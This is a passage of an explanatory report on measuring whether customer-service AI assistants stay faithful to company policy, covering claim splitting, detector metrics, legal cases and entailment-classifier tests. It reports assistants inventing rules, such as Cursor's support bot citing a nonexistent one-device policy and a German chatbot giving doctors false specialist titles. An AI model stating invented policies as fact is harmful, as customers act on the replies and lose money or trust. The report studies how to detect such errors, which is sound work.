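# Measuring whether customer-service AI assistants stay faithful to company policy

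## What it means for an assistant to be faithful to a policy

A customer-service AI assistant is a program that answers customers' questions in ordinary language for a company or public body. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Customers ask about refunds, deadlines, fees and eligibility, and they often act on the reply. Sometimes the assistant states a rule that does not exist. Such a reply tends to read as well as a true one, so the error can go unnoticed until a customer relies on it.

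Researchers and companies have built automatic checks to catch these replies. Judging the checks requires a fixed definition of a mismatch between a reply and a policy, and a fixed way to count the mismatches each check catches.

### From the question to the reply

A language model alone is an unreliable source for a company's rules, because the rules may have changed after its training ended or may never have been in its training text. Companies therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them.

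*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such assistant. LinkedIn gathers its help articles, learning content and product documentation into one store, splits them into chunks, and tags each document with a product, a locale and a date. When a question arrives, the assistant decides whether to search and what to search for. The system searches by both wording and meaning, then re-orders the results. The model receives the top passages with a record of their sources and writes the reply.

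Finding the right passage can be difficult. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in which the model answers from an entry in a list of frequently asked questions, asks the customer for a missing detail, or hands over to a person. On 309 past queries, the search put the right entry in its top fifty results 96.76% of the time, but the re-ordering step put it first only 56.31% of the time. A model working from such results may see the right rule next to several similar rules that apply to something else.

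An assistant often needs more than documents to answer a customer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent for a bank's referral programme that searches the written rules and also looks up the customer's own applications, bonuses and deadlines. The term "policy source" means the documents and records that determine what the organisation's rules are and how they apply to the customer asking.

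### Faithful is different from correct

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. An answer is faithful if the policy source supports every claim in it. The source supports a claim if a careful reader would infer it from the source without assumptions or outside knowledge. This is the standard used in *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a Microsoft Research method for tracing unsupported statements. Otherwise the claim is unsupported, whether the source contradicts it, suggests it without establishing it, or does not address it. An unsupported claim about the organisation's rules, stated as fact, is a policy fabrication.

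An invented shop makes the difference from correctness easier to see. Its whole refund policy reads:

> Customers can return a purchase for a refund within 30 days if they have the receipt. Sale items are for exchange only.

Whether a reply is faithful to a policy is a separate question from whether it is correct. Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that the refund will reach her card within five working days. Even if refunds from this shop always do, the reply is unfaithful because nothing in the policy establishes the five days. Now suppose the shop extended the refund period to 45 days last week, but nobody updated the page, which still lists 30 days. An assistant that answers "30 days" is faithful to the policy it was given, even though the answer is wrong.

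Both cases turn up in practice. Stoianov and colleagues took 2,760 replies that the bank's human staff had written, split them into 8,680 factual claims, and had a language model look for each claim in the bank's documents and records. About a quarter lacked full support. Few of those claims seem to have been false: a manual review put staff errors at no more than roughly 5% of the examples inspected. About half of the unsupported claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the material available to the agent. In one case a staff member had told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours, and the documents contained no such rule. An editor added it, and an identical sentence from the agent would now count as supported. (The quarter is itself somewhat too high, since only about two thirds of the gaps the model reported in a test sample were real.)

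A reply can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. *FAITH* (2026) calls one form of this "misleading override". A model first gave the right answer, then received a retrieved passage with misleading information and changed its answer to match. A check that compares the reply with that passage would not detect the error.

A strict measure of faithfulness counts a statement as a failure if the source doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses with human annotations, takes this approach. If a response said that a restaurant took credit cards and the source didn't mention it, the annotators marked the claim as unsupported even though it might be true. *RAGTruth* uses this rule because models often get such details wrong, partly since what they learned in training goes out of date. It also tags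 these cases so that others can count them differently, and *HalluciNot* (2025) puts common-knowledge statements in a separate category. The strict rule is better for company policy because very little about a particular shop's refunds is common knowledge, and a model that guesses correctly today can't detect a later change in the policy.

### Four ways to get a refund policy wrong

The clearest failure is contradicting the policy. For example, an assistant might tell a customer that she can get a refund on a sale item when the policy allows only an exchange. This is the easiest failure to catch because a checker can compare the reply with a specific sentence in the policy.

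An added rule is harder to catch than one that contradicts the policy. "We deduct a 10% restocking fee" doesn't conflict with the policy, because the policy doesn't mention fees. To label the claim unsupported, a checker has to establish that the fee appears nowhere in the source. A checker that receives only a few retrieved passages can't tell whether the rule doesn't exist or is in a document the search missed. Additions are also common. In *RAGTruth*, which used responses from 2023 models, added information was considerably more frequent than conflict with the source, especially in question answering.

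An assistant can also drop a condition. If the policy requires a receipt, a customer without one who is told "You can get a refund within 30 days" will make a wasted trip. A checker that looks only for words with no basis in the source will miss this error, because every word of the answer has a counterpart in the policy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which uses a language model to check summaries of financial texts, lists "omission of qualifiers" as an error type separate from invented details and flipped negations.

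Finally, the assistant may rely on a superseded version of the policy. Say the shop used to allow 60 days, and the reply still offers 60. A check against the current policy would find the claim unsupported, but a check against an old copy that the search retrieved and passed to the model would approve it. LinkedIn's system guards against this by searching only the latest snapshot of the documents, while keeping older ones on file. The checking instructions in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) put outdated information in the same class as fabricated rules and timelines. That is sensible from the customer's side, since she is equally misinformed either way, but the company has to fix its model or prompt if the rule was fabricated and its document store if the rule was outdated.

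### Splitting a reply into claims

Real replies mix faithful and unfaithful statements, so many checks assess each claim separately. For example, a customer bought a jacket in the shop's sale two weeks ago, has lost the receipt and wants her money back. The assistant replies: "Sorry to hear the jacket doesn't fit! We don't refund sale items, but you can exchange it. You have 30 days from the day you bought it, and you won't need the receipt. Shall I look up your nearest store?"

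| Part of the reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry to hear the jacket doesn't fit | Not a claim | Courtesy |
| The shop does not refund sale items | Supported | Sale items are for exchange only |
| The customer can exchange the jacket | Supported | Same sentence of the policy |
| She has 30 days to exchange it | Unsupported | The 30-day limit applies to refunds; the policy sets none for exchanges |
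| She does not need the receipt | Unsupported | The policy does not cover receipts for exchanges |
| Shall I look up your nearest store? | Not a claim | Question |

The 30-day claim is easy to mistake for a faithful one because the number does appear in the policy, but it applies to something else. Khatchadourian (2026) makes the same point in *Replayable Financial Agents* about a statement that an account exceeded its limit. Finding the same account and figures in the evidence does not establish that the balance was above the limit rather than below it.

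Two of the reply's four claims have support. Khatchadourian defines faithfulness as the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports, so the reply scores 50%. Wang and colleagues count a whole response as failed if any factual claim in it lacks a basis in the retrieved articles, so the reply fails. The choice of rule changes the results a great deal. Among the bank's staff replies, 74.8% of factual claims had full support, but only 54.8% of replies were free of unresolved claims and questions. Even if each claim has only an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, an answer with four claims has about a 19% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

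Another language model usually splits the answer into claims, and it introduces errors of its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method called Claimify that works in stages. It cuts the answer into sentences, discards those with nothing to verify, and drops any whose meaning is still ambiguous in context. It then rewrites the remaining sentences as claims that make sense on their own. In the paper's tests, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the original sentence and its context, compared with 89.1% for a rival method called DnD. At DnD's rate, roughly one in nine claims to be checked would attribute to the assistant something it didn't say. Careless splitting is a particular problem for policies because it can make a faithful reply appear to have dropped a condition. For example, "you can get a refund within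 30 days if you have the receipt" could produce the claim "you can get a refund within 30 days".

Small talk and questions are not claims because nothing in a policy source could make them true or false. Annotators who reviewed answers from Microsoft's Copilot for the Claimify tests found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences. Counting the rest as supported would overstate the assistant's faithfulness, while counting them as unsupported would flag phrases like "sorry to hear that" as unfaithful. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also excludes opinions, speculation, and instructions or suggestions in its extraction rules.

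In customer service, that last exclusion can miss claims about policy. "Send it back within 14 days" is an instruction, but it also gives the customer a deadline, which a checker should treat as a claim. Questions can also imply a rule. For example, "Shall I start the refund on your sale jacket?" implies that a refund is possible. Stoianov and colleagues checked 530 questions from the bank's staff and found that 93.2% were justified by the available information. However, they acknowledge that their error rate for the AI agent covers only its answers and leaves out any false assumptions in its clarifying questions.

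### Measuring a detector

A detector is any automatic check that labels a claim or an answer as supported or unsupported. To measure one, researchers run it on answers that people have labelled and compare the results. The human annotators sometimes disagree with each other. Pairs of annotators for *RAGTruth* agreed on 91.8% of responses, and on 78.8% of the exact stretches of text at fault.

Suppose that an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unsupported, and a detector checks them all.

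| | Detector flags | Detector lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are unsupported before any check, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of supported answers that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Flag precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 135, or about 30%. So a detector that catches four fifths of the bad answers still produces flags that are wrong seven times in ten, simply because good answers outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1. (The errors that remain among the 865 answers let through depend on the base rate too.)

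With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, flag precision is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the same detector, raising the base rate to 20% increases precision to 67%, while lowering it to 1% reduces precision to about 7%. Precision measured on a test set full of bad answers is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where they are rare.

The 5% base rate in the example is realistic. In a test on only 100 LinkedIn support interactions, with a language model as judge, Wang and colleagues measured rates of 4.8% to 6.2% for three simpler RAG set-ups and under 0.1% for their full system. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the example detector's flags would be false alarms. Rates are higher on other tasks, such as summarising a document, for which Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading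 developers.

Accuracy is a bad guide here. The example detector labels 89.5% of answers correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95%. Many researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of supported answers that aren't flagged. It is 85% for the example detector and 50% for the one that never flags. But balanced accuracy doesn't show how errors divide between false alarms and missed unsupported claims, which is what a deployer most needs to know. Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker, which combines three models, against the strictest of the three alone on 2,992 claims. The two had nearly the same balanced accuracy, but the combined checker's false alarm rate was 2.7 percentage points lower and its detection rate was 2.0 points lower.

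Papers also disagree about which class to call "positive". Hobbs and Hinson use it for supported claims, so their "true-negative rate" is the detection rate. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson use "false positive" for a supported claim that the method wrongly rejects, which is a false alarm. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) likewise prompts its judge to answer "True" when an answer is unsupported. This choice can change a detector's scores considerably. The detector in the table has a precision of 30% and a recall (the share of positives found) of 80% when unsupported answers are the positive class, but 99% and 90% on the same data when supported answers are. All detector results from here on follow the definitions given with the table, converted where a paper used the opposite convention.

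## Two invented policies: Air Canada and Cursor

Two of the best-known cases of an assistant misstating a company's rules come from Air Canada and from Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's website, while Cursor's support assistant cited a rule the company had never made. A check that would have stopped the first reply could easily have passed the second.

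### Air Canada: a refund after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to Moffatt's screenshot, quoted in part in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where the policy excluded requests made after travel was complete.

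Moffatt paid the ordinary fare for a one-way ticket for the next day and, on 16 November, for another one home. Moffatt first applied for a refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

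Without a lawyer, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

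Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on another page of the site. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A defence based on the airline's contract terms failed because Air Canada never submitted them.

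In February 2024 Rivers ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, made up of CA$650.88 in damages, CA$36.14 in interest and CA$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Moffatt had claimed CA$880, but that estimate used a reduced fare without taxes and airport charges.

The *Moffatt* decision doesn't establish that a language model made up the policy, although people often cite the case as an example of this. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a payments trade article, attributes the error to a system that did not recognise the limits of its knowledge. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the exchange took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply could just as well have been stored text that an employee had written and nobody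 had updated. So while the case is useful evidence about who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer, it is very weak evidence of how often language models make such errors.

### Cursor: one device per subscription

There is no such doubt about Cursor, whose AI support program, "Sam", described a policy that did not exist. In April 2025 the code editor began logging some users out when they switched between machines. Several of them wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam". One reply, which eWeek quotes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

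The story spread through Reddit and Hacker News, two forums that many programmers read, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He explained that customers could use Cursor on several machines and that the reply had come from "a front-line AI support bot".

According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which excerpts a report from The Register, Anysphere had recently changed how it secured login sessions. But the logouts seem to have come from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. On slow connections, this created unwanted sessions. Anysphere fixed the fault, refunded the developer who had raised the issue, and began labelling AI-written replies in its email support.

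The label lets customers know they are reading an AI-assisted reply, which Sam's signature did not, but it does not reduce the number of fabrications. Anysphere also kept using automated support. Truell described AI-assisted replies as the "first filter" for support email, and by December 2025 an AI help desk was handling 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees, according to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025).

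### Which checks could have caught them

Neither company has published an analysis of what checks, if any, its assistant had. The analysis below is inferred from the assistants' replies and what is known of the policies.

Air Canada's reply contains at least three claims. The first, that the airline offers reduced bereavement fares, is true. The linked page contradicts the second, that a customer who has already travelled can apply for one. The third, that the deadline is 90 days from the issue of the ticket, has no support in the part of the page that the tribunal quotes. Because the reply linked to the page, a detector could have compared the two without searching for the right document. Both texts are short, and they disagree on a plain point. If the replies were stored texts, the airline could have compared each one with its linked page before any customer saw it, and again whenever either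 text changed.

The comparison would have found no conflict if the 90-day rule came from an old internal answer sheet and the checker had used that sheet instead of the page. A comparison also shows only that two texts conflict, so somebody at the airline would still have had to decide which one was the policy. Rivers did not think customers should have to decide that.

Sam's reply is a harder case because Cursor had no rule on devices for it to contradict. A detector that looks only for contradictions would have missed it. Entailment classifiers judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, but they help here only if the company treats "left open" as a failure. The checker would also have had to search all of Cursor's documents, not just the passages retrieved for the reply. Truell mentioned that Cursor's settings list a user's active sessions. A help page about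 that list, if there was one, would have been indirect evidence against a one-device rule, but it would not have ruled one out, because a list of sessions doesn't show how many the company allows.

A detector strict enough to block Sam's reply would presumably also block many useful ones, because most of the unsupported claims in the bank's staff replies were probably true.

Even a perfect detector could only have blocked Sam's email, not supplied a better one. The customers wanted to know why Cursor kept logging them out, but the company had not yet diagnosed the fault, so probably no document contained the answer. If the software had rejected the reply and asked the model to try again from the same documents, the model would still have lacked the information to explain the cause correctly. The remaining option was to abstain, by replying that the documents did not explain the logouts and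 passing the customer to a person. That might also have helped the engineers, because several reports of unexplained logouts would look like a bug to staff, whereas customers who are told that the logouts are a security feature have little reason to report them.

### A German case with a documented repair

More is known about how the chatbot worked in a case that came before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. Its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said yes, and in answer to two more questions it gave them two other titles. Neither man had completed any specialist training, and two of the three titles do not exist.

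According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW published after bringing the case, Aesthetify's own texts contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. But the website had advertised that other doctors at the company, some of whom had since left, held specialist titles. The model may have attributed one doctor's title to another, much as an assistant can apply a refund deadline to an exchange, but the court did not investigate the cause.

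After a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed. One change was an added instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist. The other was a filter that removed the word from the model's replies. The filter is about the simplest detector possible. It catches every reply containing the word, including true ones about colleagues who do hold the title, and it would miss a false claim worded differently. It also protects against only one error, which somebody had already found.

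The court nevertheless took the quick fix as proof that the company had been in control all along, and held that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct. The judges reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery will obviously ask about qualifications, so Aesthetify should have foreseen the question and made the change before launch. They also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and will check the facts. The court thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company that expected customers to distrust its chatbot would be unlikely to install one. The judges left open whether a company would also answer for errors that a user provokes with leading questions.

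The German law firm Härting argues that nobody can foresee every answer when setting up an assistant, so a company will often learn of a breach only from the faulty answer. The court's reasoning is easier to accept for a predictable question, such as one about a doctor's qualifications, than for the many unusual ones.

### How low the error rate has to be

The rulings in *Moffatt* and Hamm both hold the company responsible for its false statements, but under different standards. Negligent misrepresentation, the basis for *Moffatt*, depends on whether the company took reasonable care. Air Canada could have argued that it did by showing how it tested its chatbot and how rarely the chatbot erred, but it offered no such evidence. The German order did not depend on carelessness; a false answer to an ordinary question was enough. Aesthetify now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition.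 DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability in effect, meaning liability regardless of care. That fits the German decision better than the Canadian one.

The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the Canadian small-claims decision does not bind courts abroad. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. Still, the law is moving fairly consistently toward holding companies responsible for their AI systems. A Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still contest causation and foreseeability.

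Regulators and insurers have begun to treat such errors as an ordinary business risk. PYMNTS reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 oversight report. In May 2025 the Lloyd's of London insurance market introduced a policy, sold through a start-up called Armilla, that covers a business when a customer or third party sues over harm from an underperforming AI product. Deciding whether a product has underperformed requires an earlier measurement of how well it was supposed to perform.

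These cases don't establish a tolerable error rate, and the cost of direct compensation alone would not justify requiring a very low one. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year and 0.1% of its answers are unsupported. If one in a hundred of those 1,000 answers led to damages like Moffatt's, the company would owe about CA$6,500. Some errors would cost far more. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal post, discusses an anonymous account from February 2026 of a British business whose chatbot invented an 80% discount, after which the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. Errors can also drive customers away without a lawsuit, as when Anysphere lost subscribers.

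An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Several Cursor users received the same invented policy, and Aesthetify's chatbot gave a false answer to all three versions of one question. If Air Canada's reply was a stored text, every bereaved customer who asked got the wrong rule. An assistant that is right 99.9% of the time overall can still be wrong every time on a particular subject. For a company in Aesthetify's position, the error rate on the few questions that customers are certain to ask, and whose answers they will act on, matters more than the average over all questions.

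## Entailment classifiers tested on four companies' support chats

An entailment classifier is a small language model trained only to estimate whether someone who read one text would conclude that a second text is true. To check a support assistant, a company pairs a passage from the policy source with a sentence from the assistant's reply. The classifiers need little enough compute to run on every sentence before a customer sees it. In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) tested several on support chats from a bank, a credit union, a telecom company and a fintech company.

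### From a pair of texts to a verdict

For each pair, the classifier returns three probabilities, which add up to 1, that the passage entails the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither, which researchers call "neutral". The table gives made-up but plausible scores for four sentences, checked against the invented shop's policy, which allows refunds within 30 days with a receipt but only exchanges for sale items.

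| Sentence in the reply | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can exchange a sale item | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| You can get a refund on a sale item | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| We deduct a 10% restocking fee | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| You can get a refund within 30 days | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Neutral and contradicted sentences are both unsupported, so a detector needs only the entailment score and a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the sentences about the refund on sale items and the restocking fee, but not the other two.

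The sentence about 30 days should not have passed. It leaves out the receipt requirement, so the policy does not entail it. But nearly everything in the sentence matches the policy, and a classifier tends to score such a sentence as mostly supported. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would catch it, but would also flag any faithful sentence that paraphrases the policy loosely enough to score 0.75. If a loose paraphrase and a sentence that drops a condition get the same score, no threshold can separate them.

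Real policies run to many pages, but many classifiers can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software company Deepchecks gets around this limit. The company's program cuts the reply into claims of at most 60 tokens, and a small classifier discards greetings and other text with nothing to check. The program also cuts the source documents into chunks, finds the ones most relevant to each claim, and scores the claim against each of them. It then combines the scores, giving extra weight to the low ones.

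Combining scores across passages is simple if each rule is stated in one place. *RAGulator* (Poey, Liu and Zhong, 2025) counts a sentence as supported if any one chunk supports it, which can go wrong when a policy is spread across several chunks. If one page of the shop's website gives the 30-day limit and another requires the receipt, "you can get a refund within 30 days" counts as supported by the first page, even though the sentence omits the receipt requirement.

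Evaluators must also combine the sentence scores into one verdict on the whole reply. Averaging them hides errors. If three sentences score 0.96 and an invented fee scores 0.03, the average is 0.73 and the reply passes. A stricter rule fails the reply if any sentence fails. Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMix*, applied that rule to MiniCheck, a detector that takes one sentence and one document and returns a yes-or-no label. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that few human-labelled examples existed to train MiniCheck on, so its developers had GPT-4 write unsupported ones.

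### Chats from four companies

An ordinary entailment classifier would score small talk such as "we can look into that for you" as neutral, so a detector built on it would flag the sentence. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore built RAGHalu, a system with two classifiers in sequence. The first identifies sentences that contain a checkable claim. The second labels each of those sentences as supported or unsupported by the retrieved help articles.

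The paper illustrates this with an invented exchange about a car loan. The help article gives 5.5% as a typical mortgage rate, but the assistant offers the customer a car loan at rates from 5.5%. RAGHalu should skip "Sure I can help with that", flag the sentence about the rate, and accept the one that gives the bank's web address.

For the real data, the researchers took about 50 past conversations from each company. All four companies' assistants ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers also gave the same conversations and articles to four openly available models, to get replies that were more varied and that they could use to train a commercial product. Three annotators then labelled the sentences. Their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

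| Company | Nothing to check | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported, in the 20% kept for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70 | 64 | 68 | about 14 |
| Credit union | 180 | 53 | 78 | about 16 |
| Telecom | 330 | 71 | 159 | about 32 |
| Fintech | 230 | 104 | 168 | about 34 |

Half of the sentences had nothing to check, and 62% of the rest were unsupported. Many of the replies came from models that never served the companies' customers, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how often the companies' assistants misled them.

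The team reports F1 scores, which combine flag precision *p* and detection rate *d* into one number, 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*), that is high only if both are high. The example detector that caught 40 of 50 unsupported answers and raised 95 false alarms has an F1 of 0.43. The next table gives F1 for detecting unsupported sentences, measured on sentences that the annotators had already marked as checkable.

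| Detector | Bank | Credit union | Telecom | Fintech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGHalu's second classifier | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the same data | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Google's entailment model | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 with a written instruction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Vectara's detector | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
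| RoBERTa, a general entailment model | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

A working system also has to find the checkable sentences itself. The second classifier will probably flag any small talk that the first lets through, and it never checks a real claim that the first discards. With both steps included, RAGHalu's F1 for unsupported sentences fell to 0.85. GPT-3.5, asked to choose among all three labels, scored 0.60. The team also trained a single classifier with three labels, which scored 0.79 and often confused small talk with unsupported claims.

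### How much weight the scores can bear

The test sets were very small. The bank's had about 14 unsupported sentences, so missing one lowers a perfect F1 score to 0.96, and missing one while also raising one false alarm lowers it to 0.93. The gap between Google's model and RAGHalu on the bank's chats is therefore smaller than the effect of one misclassified sentence. If a detector catches 13 of 14 unsupported sentences, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 69% to 99%.

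The comparison with GPT-3.5 is more reliable, since RAGHalu did better at all four companies, on about 95 unsupported test sentences in total. But the GPT-3.5 version was from June 2023, and the team gave it a short instruction with no examples of supported and unsupported claims. The result shows that a small trained classifier could beat a cheap general model of that period.

F1 also depends on the base rate, because flag precision does. The example detector scored 0.43 at a base rate of 5%, but would score 0.86 at 62%, the rate in these chats. Zimmerman and colleagues don't give precision and detection rate separately. If both were 93% for RAGHalu's second classifier, its false-alarm rate was about 11%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 30% of its flags would be right at a base rate of 5%.

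The team also split the data at random, so sentences about the same help article may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier. A further experiment partly addresses this concern, because the team trained classifiers on three companies' sentences and tested them on the fourth's. The classifiers ranked a random unsupported sentence as more suspect than a random supported one 97% of the time for the bank, 96% for the fintech company, 95% for the credit union and 92% for the telecom company, where chance is 50%. For each company, results were best when the training data included its own sentences, though the differences were mostly a few points.

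Consistent labels seem to have mattered more than the number of examples. The public training data included about 900 sentences that the team had labelled by its own definitions. For a classifier trained only on public data, removing these sentences cut the credit union's result from 93% to 56%, barely better than guessing, although tens of thousands of other training examples remained. A company training its own detector would probably gain more from a few hundred carefully labelled replies than from a large public collection labelled with a slightly different definition of "supported".

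### Long inputs and nearly right sentences

On a public collection of biographies, where inputs averaged about 1,200 tokens, all the detectors made more mistakes as their input got longer. The correlation between length and the share of wrong labels ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, and models limited to short inputs were generally affected most. The companies' inputs were much shorter, averaging from about 100 tokens at the credit union to about 320 at the telecom company. This made the task fairly easy, so a company that passes whole policy pages to its detector can expect lower scores than those reported here.

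RAGHalu was also wrong more often the worse the retrieved article matched the customer's question. This is a problem because an assistant is most likely to fill the gap with an invented rule when the match is poor. According to the paper, the detector will flag nearly everything if none of the articles fit.

The most relevant recurring error is accepting a "mostly-supported" sentence, which has one wrong detail among several right ones. RAGHalu accepted a sentence that described a motorcycle racer's career correctly but gave the wrong dates of birth and death. It also accepted a sentence saying that a politician "returned" to South Carolina after the Revolutionary War, which implies he was alive during the war, although he was born after it. Both examples come from public biographies, but a refund rule stated without its receipt condition has the same structure and is likely to be accepted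 for the same reason.

Splitting sentences into smaller claims would help with the wrong dates, but Zimmerman and colleagues judged the extra step impractical for production. It would not reliably help with a dropped condition, because the sentence has no false part to split off.

Other apparent errors came from the labels. Some datasets gave one label to several sentences, and in some cases RAGHalu was right and the human annotator was wrong. The team's distinction between small talk and claims is also hard to apply. The paper lists "please visit a branch for assistance" as a sentence with nothing to check. But when a real reply told the customer to call or visit a branch to obtain an account number, the annotators marked that sentence as unsupported. Like "send it back within 14 days", that instruction contains a rule.

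The same reply said the company could not give out account numbers by phone or online "for security reasons". No help article supported this claim, which is similar to the one-device rule that Cursor's assistant invented. GPT-3.5 and Mistral both performed better when they checked one sentence at a time. GPT-3.5's average F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.83 when it received several sentences together, on a slightly different version of the measure.

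Cost was a large part of the case for small classifiers. The team estimated that RAGHalu cost about a fifth as much per check as GPT-3.5, which would save a telecom company with two million conversations a month about $105,000 a year at the prices of the time. But RAGHalu was slower, averaging 391 milliseconds per check against 295 for GPT-3.5.

### A bank's credit policy

Poey and colleagues work at OCBC, a Singapore bank that runs their detector in its own systems. They tested it on 184 answers, 40.2% of them unsupported, about the credit policies that officers consult when approving loans. This test is closer than most to the use of a policy assistant, although the users are employees rather than customers.

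RAGulator's main version is a classifier from the same DeBERTa family as RAGHalu. It scored an F1 of 0.80 on the credit-policy answers, compared with 0.68 for Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger general model given a simple instruction. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.81. RAGAS, a method in which a language model splits an answer into claims and checks each one, scored highest at 0.83. But RAGAS processed only one sentence about every 12 seconds, while RAGulator processed 19 a second on less powerful hardware. With so few answers, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 in F1 mean little.

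The same classifier scored 0.94 on held-out examples of the kind it had trained on, 13 points higher than its score on real policy answers. The training data probably explains the gap. The team made many of the unsupported examples by pairing a sentence from a summary with an unrelated article, so the sentence was usually about a different subject. They also took the contradictions from one standard entailment dataset but dropped the neutral pairs. The classifier therefore saw few of the cases that matter most for a policy assistant, those like the restocking fee, where the added rule is on the right subject and doesn't contradict the policy.

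In live use, OCBC sends each sentence to the detector as soon as the language model finishes it, and shows it to the officer only if it passes. The software can drop a flagged sentence or have the model search again and rewrite it. Dropping a wrongly flagged sentence can remove a condition of the policy. For example, if the assistant writes "You can get a refund within 30 days. You will need the receipt" and the software drops the second sentence, the officer won't see the receipt requirement.

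### Longer documents and noisier labels

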